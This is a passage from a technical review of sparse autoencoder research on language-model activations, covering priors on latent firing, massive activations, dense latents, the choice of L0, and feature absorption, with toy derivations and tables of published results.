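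The favourable interpretation is that the lower peak comes from interference and the upper peak from the feature. A spike-and-slab prior with some noise predicts this pattern if the slab is well away from zero. A single exponential cannot produce two peaks because its density always decreases.

Two peaks can also mean that the SAE has divided a feature badly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* studies cases where a specific feature usually fires together with a general one. The specific feature's latent can come to include part of the general feature's direction, so the general latent fires weakly or not at all when both features are present. Suppose the general feature always has strength 1 when active, and the specific latent supplies 0.7 of it whenever both are present. The general latent will then read 0.3 on tokens with both features and 1 on tokens with only the general feature.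 A comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about features that fire together, mentions a method that looks for such split activations as a sign of this problem.

The histogram alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to compare the texts that produce the two peaks. If the lower peak contains clear examples of the concept, the latent is probably activating too weakly on the feature.

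### Do features take negative values?

Zhu and colleagues argued for signed latents partly because AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK, but this advantage is not reliable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK reconstructed them better on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a vision model, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results.

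*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* makes a fairer comparison by giving the signed SAE half as many latents as the non-negative one. The signed SAE reconstructed activations at least as well in three of six settings, and nearly as well in the other three. We would expect this if many features came in opposite pairs. But the share of dead latents was also 35 to 82 percentage points higher in the non-negative SAEs, so much of their extra size was unused.

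Between 4 and 77 per cent of signed latents fired often enough in both directions for the researchers to calibrate them, depending on the model, layer component and dictionary size. In a blinded audit, though, a latent's two directions rarely had meanings that a person would call opposites, and the same was true of the other designs in the comparison.

Superposition could explain the mismatch. When two rarely active features share one dimension, a network can do best by giving them exactly opposite directions, regardless of what the features mean. Bal's toy model contained five such pairs. In a non-negative SAE, one latent could lie along the line shared by both features but never fire for one of them. Removing the latent had no effect on that feature, but pushing along the latent's direction with the right sign still steered the feature. A signed latent would represent both features, and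 its sign would show which one was present, without implying that they are opposite in meaning.

Signed latents can still be useful for control: in the sign-aware experiments, a single latent steered the model in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not. A symmetric slab may therefore suit the geometry of activations better than it suits the meanings of features. If two unrelated features point in opposite directions along the same line, they may also differ in strength and frequency, and a symmetric prior cannot represent those differences.

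### Massive activations

The flat slab that replaced the exponential also has a weakness. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates, mostly on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these activations can concentrate 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in a model's middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component.

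Massive activations look like a separate population. For Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, Delisle and Tan tried discarding activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cut-off removed about 0.8 per cent of the activations at the layers they tested, so hardly any lengths fell between 5 and 20 times the median. Under an exponential distribution, 3 per cent would exceed 5 times the median and only about one in a million would exceed 20 times. To reconstruct massive activations, latents must take values that an exponential prior fitted to ordinary tokens would make practically impossible.

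A flat slab allows such values but does not favor one way of building them over another. If an activation has a component of 100 along the dominant direction, one latent pointing that way can supply all of it. Two latents at 45 degrees on either side can also supply it with values of 71 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK allows both solutions if k is at least 2. The L1 norm is 100 for the first solution and 141 for the second, so an L1 penalty favors the first.

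Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. They then checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in another run.

| Model | Variance on dominant direction | TopK | JumpReLU | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
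| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 12% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

A separate GPT-2 experiment added an L1 penalty to TopK. The share of matched latents rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1 per cent. TopK with an L1 penalty encodes a spike-and-slab prior with an exponential slab. The limit k sets how many latents fire, and the penalty weight sets how strongly they are expected to fire, so rare features no longer have to be weak.

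A penalty can produce the same error in every run, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right. The two-latent example also simplifies the mechanism. After Delisle and Tan added the penalty, 73 per cent of the top 50 latents still pointed only partly along the dominant direction. The runs had settled on similar partial directions, and no single latent represented the dominant direction by itself.

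Their preferred remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back after reconstruction, which leaves the prior unchanged. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell in every model they tested, by up to 34 per cent.

The Gaussian noise model describes the SAE's reconstruction error, not the activations, so massive activations alone do not refute it. Less than 0.3 per cent of that error lay along the dominant direction. This is compatible with the model, since equal noise in all of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would put 0.13 per cent there.

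When one direction dominates the variance, the noise variance is easy to misjudge. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Setting the noise variance to 2.5 per cent of the total, as Olshausen and colleagues did for images, would make it more than 20 times the variance in all the other directions combined.

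*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that large coordinates that stay nearly constant across tokens can hold a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input, so the latent never fires. Subtracting the average activation before training fixes this. The problem was severe in some protein models, but Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on all the language models they compared.

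The paper also tests whether activations are Gaussian before any penalty has influenced the latents. Before training, each latent measures the activation along a random direction. If these measurements were Gaussian, a latent whose average was more than about 4.3 standard deviations below zero would almost never fire in 100,000 samples. In some layers, such latents did fire because the measurements had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A sum of many weak, independent features would be nearly Gaussian, so a few strong contributions probably dominate some of the activations in those layers.

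## How often do features fire, and how many fire on one token?

The prior behind an L0 penalty gives every latent the same firing rate, which was 0.31 per cent in the earlier example with 50 of 16,384 latents active. If codes came from this prior, nearly every latent's measured rate over a million tokens would fall between 0.28 and 0.33 per cent. In trained SAEs, the most frequent latents can fire more than a thousand times as often as the least frequent.

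The penalty does nothing to prevent some latents from firing much more often than others. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, point out that the L0 penalty on a batch depends only on the average firing rate across latents. Two latents that fire on 1 and 9 per cent of tokens incur the same total penalty as two that each fire on 5 per cent. TopK doesn't prevent unequal rates either, since k fixes only the average. This is consistent with the prior, which gives the same probability to every pattern of firings with the same total. Nearly equal rates are typical under the prior only because far more patterns have nearly equal rates than very unequal ones. MAP estimation compares individual patterns, so the number of patterns of each kind doesn't affect the result.

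A penalty on the squared firing rates would encode a belief in equal rates more directly, because the average squared rate equals the square of the average rate plus the variance of the rates. Smith and colleagues argue against this penalty, saying it would eliminate rare latents along with frequent ones.

### Firing rates follow a power law

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often latents fired on 100,000 unseen tokens in three TopK SAEs, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. They ranked the latents from most to least frequent and found that frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20. An exponent of −1 means the thousandth latent fires a tenth as often as the hundredth. The average squared activation, a measure of the energy a latent contributes, had exponents between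 −1.03 and −1.27. Both fits were good only in the middle of the ranking. Among the rarest and weakest latents, frequency and squared activation fell faster than a power law.

Average squared activation combines how often a latent fires with how strongly. If the two rankings put the latents in roughly the same order, the similar exponents suggest that rare latents are about as strong as common ones when they fire. The exponential prior behind L1 predicts that rare latents are weaker. But this is weak evidence against L1's prior, because TopK keeps only the largest pre-activations, so a latent has to be fairly strong to count as firing.

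Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a slightly different curve to the SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released:

firing rate at rank r ∝ 1/(r + β)^α

The fit had an R² of 0.982, and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. For activations of GPT-2's size, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The offset β flattens the top of the curve. Some flattening is unavoidable because a latent can fire at most once per token. In the example with 16,384 latents and 50 active, a pure 1/r law would require the most frequent latent to fire almost five times per token.

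With Ayonrinde's values, the same example gives the rates below. The last two columns apply the spike-and-slab formula from earlier, λ = 2σ² log((1 − w)/w), to each latent separately.

| Rank | Firing rate | Matching λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | −3.2σ² | none |
| 10 | 39% | 0.9σ² | 1.0σ |
| 100 | 6.1% | 5.5σ² | 2.3σ |
| 1,000 | 0.64% | 10.1σ² | 3.2σ |
| 16,384 | 0.04% | 15.7σ² | 4.0σ |
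| All, if rates were equal | 0.31% | 11.6σ² | 3.4σ |

For the 94 per cent of latents ranked below 1,000, the threshold varies only between 3.2σ and 4.0σ, so a single λ is a tolerable approximation. It is a very bad approximation at the top of the ranking. The most frequent latent is on more often than off, so the matching prior would put a negative penalty on its firing, but a single positive λ penalises every latent. Just under 60 latents would fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and they would account for about 28 per cent of all firings.

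*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar concentration across several hundred SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequent latents accounted for 7.8 per cent of the total activation on each input, and in some SAEs they accounted for more than 30 per cent. The dictionaries had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, so the share would have been at most 0.25 per cent if all latents fired equally often and equally strongly. In GPT-2 Small, SAEs with a lower L0 also tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few latents. This tendency appeared in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. Zhang and Wang ask whether a stronger sparsity constraint breaks activations into finer parts or mostly suppresses the minor latents.

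### Are latents distributed like words?

Word frequencies follow almost the same curve. Ayonrinde cites α = 1 and β = 2.7 for written English and suggests that latents may be distributed like words for similar reasons, since both are units of meaning.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this resemblance to search in *Latent Terms*. They trained TopK SAEs on models that turn text into vectors for search, then treated each latent as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula designed for word counts. This worked better than the model's own scoring method on two of the three search models. The latents' frequencies were roughly word-like, but more latents were very common, and frequency then fell more gradually with rank. These models encode text rather than generate it, so the result applies only loosely to language models like GPT-2.

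One simple possible explanation is that many latents just detect particular words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that single tokens activated 76 per cent of the latents in one public SAE. But the latents don't directly match the vocabulary's frequencies. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looked at latents in the earliest layer of GPT-2 Small that each respond to one token. About two thirds corresponded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and only 5.7 per cent to the 1,000 most common tokens, such as "the" and "of".

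Latent frequencies are also an imperfect guide to the frequencies of the model's features. If an SAE splits one common feature between ten latents, each latent will fire on fewer tokens than the feature does. Latent frequencies also depend on how the SAE was trained. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three kinds of SAE, all with an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.43 per cent of tokens in TopK SAEs, 0.24 per cent in SAEs that also used gradients to choose latents, and 1.10 per cent in SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output.

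The steep tail may also be partly a training effect. Ayonrinde suggests that latents which fire rarely receive few updates, become less useful, and so fire even more rarely until they die. If so, the rarest features may occur more often than their latents fire. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) leaves its main question open partly because its predictions of how SAEs improve with size depend on the true feature frequencies, which nobody knows.

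The evidence rules out a single firing rate for all latents. No documented splitting or training effect is large enough to turn equal rates into a thousandfold range, and this wide range recurs across models and SAE designs.

### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Researchers have studied the latents that fire most often more than the rest. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. An SAE's L0, the average number of latents active on a token, limits how many can be dense. If L0 is 50, at most 500 latents can fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and at most 55 can fire on more than 90 per cent.

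Researchers first thought dense latents were a flaw in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of them in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and found them harder to interpret than other latents. The difference in number is consistent with the penalties, because the L1 penalty on a Gated SAE's gates discourages latents from firing both often and strongly. Gao and colleagues found that the same few dense latents recurred in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. One fired more and more as the text went on and was active on about 40 per cent of tokens. Others came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which Gao and colleagues attributed to a failure of optimisation.

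Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure creates dense latents. They took the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace those latents spanned from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned about as many dense latents as the original. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

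This shows that something in the activations makes SAEs learn dense latents, but not that each dense latent is a feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

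One would expect the opposite pairs if the model stores a quantity, such as position in a sentence, as a coordinate that can be positive or negative, because a non-negative code needs one latent for each sign. Sun and colleagues found an opposite partner for most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the pairs disappear when the SAE can use negative values. The paper also derives that a variable should get a pair unless it sits at its minimum on more than half of tokens. In that case it needs only one latent, which fires on less than half of tokens.

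That would explain why the dense latents in Gemma never fired on more than half of tokens, but the limit isn't universal. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a very small number of latents active on almost every token. It also found no relation between how often a latent fired and how easy it was to interpret.

Sun and colleagues identified six roles for dense latents in Gemma 2 2B:

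- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.
- Meaningful-word latents, in the early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in".
- Context-binding latents, in the middle layers, stand for different ideas in different texts. In one text, a pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.
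- Alphabet latents, in the final layer, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter.
- Nullspace latents lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. Some of them control how confident the prediction is.
- One pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component.

The evidence for these roles varies, and for the nullspace latents it is causal. Removing one pair made the model's predictions more confident, and the effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales activations before the output. This suggests that the model lengthens the activation in a direction with little direct effect on the output, so that rescaling weakens everything else. To test context-binding latents, Sun and colleagues pushed activations along each direction and had another language model judge which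 idea the resulting text resembled. For the casino pair, the judge was undecided in 4 per cent of cases when its examples came from the same text and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. A latent like this has no fixed meaning, so looking for what its strongest examples have in common would be misleading. The six roles cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

If some features are dense, a penalty that removes dense latents makes the SAE less faithful. Smith and colleagues tried such a penalty on Gemma 2 9B. It acts like an ordinary L0 penalty on rare latents but grows with the square of the firing rate for frequent ones. It largely eliminated latents that fired on more than about 10 per cent of tokens, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. The remaining latents tended to be somewhat easier to interpret when weighted by how often they fired. But Smith and colleagues were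 unsure whether this was an improvement, since the penalty might split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* went further, arguing that if the frequent latents span a subspace the model uses, breaking them up moves the SAE further from the model even when interpretability scores go up.

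These findings would better fit a prior with two parts, a small dense component that can take either sign and a large sparse one. Sun and colleagues suggest SAE designs along these lines.

### The wrong L0 gives the wrong directions

The average number of latents that a prior expects to fire on a token (L0) matters as much as how the prior divides that number between latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in 2025 and published at ICML 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a badly chosen L0 makes the SAE learn the wrong directions, although researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between simpler codes and smaller error.

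Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. Some features fire more often than others, their firings are correlated, and an average of 11 are active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

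The SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of features because they reduce its error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built another SAE from the true features and limited it to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that learned mixtures.

A smaller case from their proof shows why. Suppose there are two features of strength 1, A and B. A is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both are active on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE may use only one latent at a time. If its directions are A and B, it reconstructs A alone perfectly but misses one feature whenever both are active, for an average error of 0.4. If the first direction instead mixes A and B in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, the average error falls to 0.15. With one latent for A and one for the diagonal between A and B, the SAE would have no error, but it would also have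 no latent for B alone.

The proof extends to any number of perpendicular features. If the direction for feature i in a correct dictionary is tilted by a small amount ε towards feature j, the squared error falls by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths on inputs where both are active but j isn't in the top k. On other inputs the error rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt reduces the overall error whenever some inputs have more than k active features. Training then moves away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there.

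The proof leaves out the SAE's offsets, which seems to matter. It predicts mixing even between features that are active together only by chance, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing between uncorrelated features in a toy model with five features. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing probably helps little unless the features are correlated. When features in the toy model were correlated, they mixed with the same sign as their correlation. Most pairs of topics in language are negatively correlated, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

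Starting training with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. When L0 began at 2 and rose to 11, many of the SAE's directions stayed wrong, whereas the SAE found the right features when L0 began at 20 and gradually came down to 11.

### Why sparsity–reconstruction plots mislead

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. In the toy model, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained SAEs at L0 values below 11. A researcher who obtained the true features of a language model would see them score worse on this comparison and discard them.

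This weakens several results from earlier sections, including the better reconstructions that Zhu and colleagues reported for AbsTopK. If the L0 in such a comparison is below the true value, the design that reconstructs better may just mix features more effectively. The toy model gives no reason for this worry when L0 is at or above the true value, but nobody knows the true value for a language model.

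### Estimating L0 from the dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it without knowing the features. For each trained SAE, they compute

c = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of dictionary directions

If the true features are perpendicular and the SAE has found them, c is zero. If two latents each absorb part of the same third feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if each has a component of 0.3 along that feature, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.09. The researcher therefore trains SAEs with a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest c.

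In the toy model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near the true L0 when the model had only 40 dimensions for its 50 features, so that the true directions overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs trained with Conerly and colleagues' recipe gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, without a target L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c with how well a handful of latents could predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks. In Llama, c had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, c was high at low L0 and almost flat over a long range above that. In both models, c began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200, which was also the L0 at which the latents predicted labels best. In layer 12 of Gemma, c was lowest at an L0 of about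 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

Most public SAEs, including many for large models, have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, their latents mix correlated features. The best evidence for the estimate is its agreement with the classification tasks, because their labels aren't used to compute c. But the tasks cover only labelled concepts, and the agreement was weaker at high L0.

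### Is there one correct L0?

The flat stretch in Gemma's curve already casts doubt on any single optimal value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum.

Results from layer 12 suggest that no single L0 suits every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the SAE's directions and plotted the distribution. A latent that mixes many features has small nonzero projections for almost all activations, which widens the peak around zero. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second group of large projections had appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This may be why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK on the classification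 tasks at high L0.

The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 25 latents can represent only half of the toy model's 50 features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active at a time, and the SAE's directions were cleanest when its L0 was near that value. Power-law frequencies imply that the correct L0 depends on dictionary size in language models too. If the common latents keep their firing rates and the power law extends to the rarer ones, a dictionary with 50 of 16,384 latents active would need 77 active at a size of about a million, so neither number is the model's true L0.

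The number of active features also varies between tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* found that fewer latents fired on common sequences of tokens, and that the SAE reconstructed these more accurately. Ayonrinde gives the extreme example of the start-of-text marker, whose activation is always the same and should need very few latents. Lubana and colleagues report that activations take up more dimensions as a text goes on. An estimate of the average number of active features can therefore be correct but still be wrong for most tokens, which matters most for TopK because it uses the same number of latents on every token.

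If features are only weakly sparse, the number active also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. The toy model can't be used to test this, because its inactive features are exactly zero.

The usual practice is still unjustified, because some L0 values are too low for nearly all latents even if no single L0 is correct. An L0 of 10 in Gemma appears to be one of these values.

### Separate budgets for latents and tokens

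Approximate Feature Activation SAEs, which *Sparse but Wrong* describes, vary the number of active latents from token to token. They add latents until the combined length of the selected features is close to the length of the activation. This method assumes that the features are nearly perpendicular, which is a belief about geometry rather than about how many features fire. The resulting L0 tends to be much higher than most researchers consider practical.

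Ayonrinde lets firing rates vary across latents instead. His Feature Choice SAE applies TopK across tokens rather than latents, so latent i fires on the mᵢ tokens in a batch where its pre-activation is highest. Any number of latents can fire on one token. As a prior, this is uniform over all patterns in which each latent i fires exactly mᵢ times. It is stricter about firing rates than a spike-and-slab prior with a separate w for each latent, which would let the counts vary by chance.

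The budgets can be equal or follow the power law. On GPT-2 Small, power-law budgets recovered over 10 percentage points more of the language model's performance than equal budgets. This comparison is the most direct test of the equal-rates assumption, because the two versions differ only in how they divide the same total. At equal sparsity, the power-law version also beat TopK, and none of its latents died, because each is given a budget of activations.

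However, Ayonrinde fine-tunes with a budget for each latent only after training the SAE with a shared budget, a design almost identical to BatchTopK. By then the latents already fire at unequal rates, so equal budgets change those rates a lot and power-law budgets change them only a little. An SAE trained with equal budgets from the start might have learned different latents and lost less performance. The test also mainly measures performance at a fixed L0, which has the same flaw as a sparsity–reconstruction plot.

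Fixed budgets also assume that the mix of text stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies language-specific latents as those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens in one language and much less often in others. A latent for Korean can fire often in a Korean newspaper and never in an English one, so its average rate over a mixed corpus does not match its rate in either language.

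## Do features fire independently of one another?

Most sparsity penalties, including L1, are sums with one term per latent, so the corresponding priors are products with one factor per latent. Under such a factorised prior, latents fire independently of one another. If a latent for France and a latent for Paris each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, they would fire together on 0.01 per cent of tokens under this prior.

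TopK departs from independence only by fixing the number of active latents. This gives every pair of latents the same tiny negative correlation, which is −0.00006 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

A prior that took account of the link between France and Paris would change the penalty for the second latent. Once the France latent is on, the spike-and-slab formula for λ gives

2σ² log((1 − q)/q)

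as the penalty for turning on the Paris latent, where q is the probability of Paris given France. If the two are independent, q is 1 per cent and the penalty is 9.2σ². If q is one half, the penalty is zero, and above one half it turns into a reward. A factorised prior charges 9.2σ² in every case.

### Concepts that often occur together

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, a different paper from the one on image patches, work out what co-occurrence does to the best possible SAE. In their toy data model, an activation is a plain sum of the concepts present:

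x = Σ cᵢvᵢ

Each cᵢ is 0 or 1, and the concept directions vᵢ are perpendicular and have length one. The paper describes an SAE by three numbers. The rate R is its average number of active latents, or L0. The distortion D is its average squared error. The polysemanticity P measures how far the dictionary's directions are from single concepts. It is the average, over those directions, of one minus the largest squared cosine with any concept. A direction that matches a concept contributes 0, and a direction halfway between two concepts contributes 1/2.

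For a dictionary in which every direction matches one concept, and no latent fires for an absent concept, they prove that

R + D = the expected number of active concepts

This is because each concept present in an activation either uses one latent or, if the code leaves it out, adds 1 to the squared error. Such a dictionary can therefore reduce the number of active latents only by adding 1 to the squared error for each latent removed.

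This law does not hold for a direction that combines two concepts, since one latent then removes two units of error. Suppose concept A occurs alone on 10 per cent of inputs, B alone on 5 per cent, and both together on 15 per cent, so the expected number of active concepts per input is 0.45. The table compares three dictionaries, with codes restricted to 0 and 1 as in the toy model.

| Dictionary | Latents allowed per input | Rate | Distortion | Sum |
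|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| A, B | 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| A, A + B | 1 or 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| A, B, A + B | 1 or more | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The dictionary with A and A + B makes an error only when B occurs alone. A single-concept dictionary would need a rate of at least 0.40, 60 per cent higher, to reach the same distortion of 0.05. The mixing in the previous section came from an L0 set too low, but here the mixed dictionary does better even when the code has room for both concepts.

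If an L0 penalty replaces the limit, the dictionary with A and B has a loss of 0.45λ, and the mixed one, with A and A + B, has a loss of 0.05 + 0.25λ. The mixed dictionary has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.25. In general, for λ below 1, the threshold is the share of B's occurrences that come without A, here 5 in 20. If the dictionary has room for a third direction, any positive λ favours adding A + B. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the example of an SAE that learns a latent for "red triangle" when the model represents colour and shape separately.

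Mencattini and colleagues stress that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. If A is present on 80 per cent of inputs and is independent of B, only 20 per cent of the inputs with B lack A, and a λ just over 0.2 is enough to favour mixing. This example is weak because the toy model leaves out offsets, which seem to prevent most mixing between uncorrelated features.

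They also prove, without any of the toy assumptions, that a stricter limit on polysemanticity never improves the best achievable rate or distortion, as is true of any added constraint. How much the limit worsens them does depend on the toy model. In a synthetic test with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, where the directions had to overlap, tightening the limit on any one of the three quantities still made the others worse.

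### An audit of interpretability metrics

Researchers can't compute P for a real language model because they don't have a list of its concepts, so they use substitute metrics. Mencattini and colleagues propose a way to check these metrics. If one SAE has a lower rate and lower distortion than another, the tradeoff suggests that it should be more polysemantic. They took TopK and ReLU SAEs for Gemma from SAEBench, a public benchmark, and counted how often each of nine metrics ranked such pairs in the opposite order. A metric that ranked pairs at random would do so half the time.

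| Metric | Wrong order, TopK | Wrong order, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Automated interpretability uses a language model to score how well an explanation of a latent predicts its firing. It is the most resource-intensive of the nine and did worst. Sparse probing tests how well a few latents predict a label. It did best on the TopK SAEs but badly on the ReLU ones.

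One weakness of the audit is that it applies a theorem about the best SAE at each rate and distortion to pairs of trained SAEs, which may not be the best. A badly trained SAE can be worse than another in rate, distortion and polysemanticity at once, and the audit would then count a correct metric as wrong. The results show that the metrics and the theory disagree, but not why.

### When one feature implies another

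A comma is always a punctuation mark, so feature B ("comma") never occurs without feature A ("punctuation mark"). Any positive sparsity penalty therefore favours mixing them, with one latent for A and another for A + B. The punctuation latent then stays off whenever the comma latent fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "feature absorption".

Their proof uses a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent latent's encoder direction is f₁ − δf₂, and the child latent's decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁.

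| Input | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 penalty on the second input is 2 − δ. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the parent's latent no longer fires on the child. In the proof, the child's direction grows longer as δ rises, which real SAEs usually prevent. With the length fixed at one, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. An L0 penalty stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, where it drops to 1.

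Chanin and colleagues also isolated the cause by training an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one feature (the child) fire only when another (the parent) did, without changing how often either fired, and the SAE absorbed the parent into the child. The loss of independence was the only important difference between the two runs. When the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

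The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE has a latent that looks like a detector for tokens starting with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for S, but it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent normally would, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if its component along the probe was deleted first.

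To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a probe could identify but the letter's own latents missed. They counted absorption when removing a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, whether the SAE used L1, JumpReLU or TopK. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. SAEBench uses a variant that, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), measures each latent's contribution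 along the probe direction instead of the effect of removing it, and so works across layers.

The effect also occurs outside spelling, which is an unusual kind of hierarchy. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, an online write-up, follows a latent for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, it fires on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents. In an SAE with 25,000 latents, the closest match fires only on variants of "she".

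The penalty can also erase the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider children that each consist of a shared parent direction plus a part of their own with length α. If k children are active at once, giving each a latent costs λk and leaves no error. Using one latent for the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper once λ exceeds

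α²k/(k − 1)

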